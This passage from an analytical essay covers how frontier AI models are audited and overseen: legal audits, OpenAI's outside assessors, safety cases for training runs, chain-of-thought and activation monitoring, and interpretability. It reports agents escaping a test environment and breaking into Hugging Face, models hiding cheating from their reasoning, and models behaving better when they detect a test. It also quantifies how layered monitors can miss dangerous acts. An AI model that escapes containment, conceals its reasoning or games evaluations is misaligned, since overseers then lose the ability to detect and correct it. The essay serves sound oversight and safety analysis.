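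Testing only the finished model is also too late to prevent some harms because, unlike an aviation component awaiting approval, a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. It also argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. An assessor would therefore have to audit the developer too, even with perfect tests of the finished model.

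### Audits against the developer's own promises

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework, covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around human oversight. The AI Office can question a developer's report and the Commission can fine the developer, but neither issues a certificate.

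Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must publish a framework on catastrophic risks that covers testing, safeguards, cybersecurity and the internal use of models. DLA Piper (2026) finds the law very similar to those of California and New York except for its audits. An independent third party must audit each large developer every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer becomes large enough, whichever is later. The audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

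Auditors also have to check whether the developer follows its own framework and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The public gets a summary. Suppose one developer promises to run 500 tests before each release to check whether its model helps with biological weapons, but runs 450, while another promises 50 and runs 50. Only the first has broken its promise, although it ran nine times as many tests. The value of the audits will therefore depend largely on whether auditors treat a weak framework as a material gap or only look for departures from it.

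The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. OpenAI's proposals for binding law also favour evaluation over approval. The company wants the federal testing centre CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The international standards it wants would not automatically create licensing or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

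### Outsiders at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the accord. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users want. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training.

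Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months. It lists four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether subversion happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

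OpenAI offers these assessors unreleased versions of models, source code and training data as each evaluation requires, which is more than a notified body gets under the AI Act, where it may get the trained model only as a last resort. But OpenAI negotiates what each assessor may examine. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the studies but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as the Illinois auditors will have to do.

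Internal messages could matter here, as PIP's purchasing records did, because employees who doubt a test result may tell one another before they tell an assessor. Assessors may also have little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside investigators had six days on site after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

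### A safety case for a training run

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare this idea with the long-standing use of safety cases in established safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

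The top claim in such a case might be "this run will not harm anyone outside the laboratory". Three supporting claims could be that training does not teach the model to cheat, that the model cannot reach the internet, and that somebody will notice and stop it if it does. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should provide evidence for each claim. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists checks on the training tasks, repeated attempts to break out of the test environment, records that nobody can alter, and live monitoring that can pause a run. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests and set limits above which a run may not proceed.

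OpenAI has some evidence from its product for the claim about monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke in. But the engineers knew about that incident when they built the system, so the replay resembles a test on training data. A new escape in September is better evidence. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. However, this is only one success, which even a monitor that catches one escape in 20 would achieve 5 per cent of the time, and OpenAI cannot count escapes that nobody noticed.

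According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, each should be able to veto the run, and the managers in charge of it should answer for the case in their performance reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how, by 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Transluce will see some of the documentation, but OpenAI's managers make the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. In IEC 61508's terms, that arrangement might satisfy an assessor at the lower safety levels, but the highest level requires assessment by a separate organisation.

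### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" is a kind of explanation, and it can be surprisingly frank. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if its reasoning and actions let a monitor detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour. For example, a model that writes "I'll change the test so that it passes" is more monitorable than one that just changes the test.

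OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything GPT-6 Astra wrote and did, including its chains of thought, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it. OpenAI now also uses activation probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript. These methods help to decide who may use a model and when to stop a run. But in the best-known release decision of 2026, the faults that prevented GPT-6.1 Astra's release were in its behaviour, and testers can find such faults by comparing what a model did with what it told the user.

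Interpretability has been most useful where a model's behaviour alone is hard to trust. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers looked for internal patterns associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic still released the model, but the finding meant that the ordinary test results were somewhat too good, which more ordinary tests would not have revealed.

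A chain of thought can be unfaithful, like any other explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answer to questions and selected the cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases. The researchers could measure faithfulness because they knew the true reason for the answer, which is seldom possible with a heat map. The hints were mostly harmless, though, and a model may have to reason more openly to carry out a long, difficult plan.

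Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep chains of thought away from the programs that grade a model during training. That removes one cause of concealment but does not guarantee openness. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that monitoring generally gets harder as models become more capable.

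### The deciding test or one layer among several?

Those who expect interpretability to become decisive start from the problem that a model may detect when it is being tested. Two models could give identical answers in every test an assessor can devise, even if one behaves well everywhere and the other only when it detects signs of a test. A reliable reading of their internal activity could distinguish them where more tests of the same kind could not. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a brain scan for models and hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most of their problems by 2027.

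OpenAI would give monitoring a similar role. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive and president proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers could cross the first limit only if they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. A developer that could not do this would have to stop at that limit, even if its model scored well on tests.

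Others think interpretability will remain one safeguard among several. Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the tools are too error-prone to give high confidence alone but still add useful evidence. In 2024, Anthropic sketched one safety case built on interpretability and others built on different safeguards, and thought it "probably infeasible" to guarantee a system's safety mathematically. The auditing experiments with hidden behaviours also support the cautious view, since the tools helped least with the models trained most strongly not to confess.

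The protection that several monitoring layers add depends on how engineers connect them and whether they miss the same acts. Suppose an activation probe, a reviewer of the model's reasoning and a reviewer of the whole transcript each miss 20 per cent of dangerous acts. If all three check everything and their misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of the acts get past them all. If the model leaves its plans out of its reasoning, the two reviewers may miss the same acts, and the figure rises towards 4 per cent. If each layer checks only what the previous one flagged, an act reaches a person only when all three flag it, so the system misses about 49 per cent even with independent errors. This arrangement saves computing time and reduces false alarms, but because it can miss so many acts, the number of layers alone should not reassure an assessor.

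The cautious view fits the present evidence better. OpenAI describes a system of several protections that reduces its dependence on any single one, even as it proposes to make monitorability the condition for going further. Before an outsider could certify that condition, developers would need an agreed measure of monitorability, with known error rates on models in which testers had planted secrets. They would also need to agree on when the limit applies. OpenAI suggests deciding this with other evaluations and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their figures and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. No outside assessor can check the figures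 OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.
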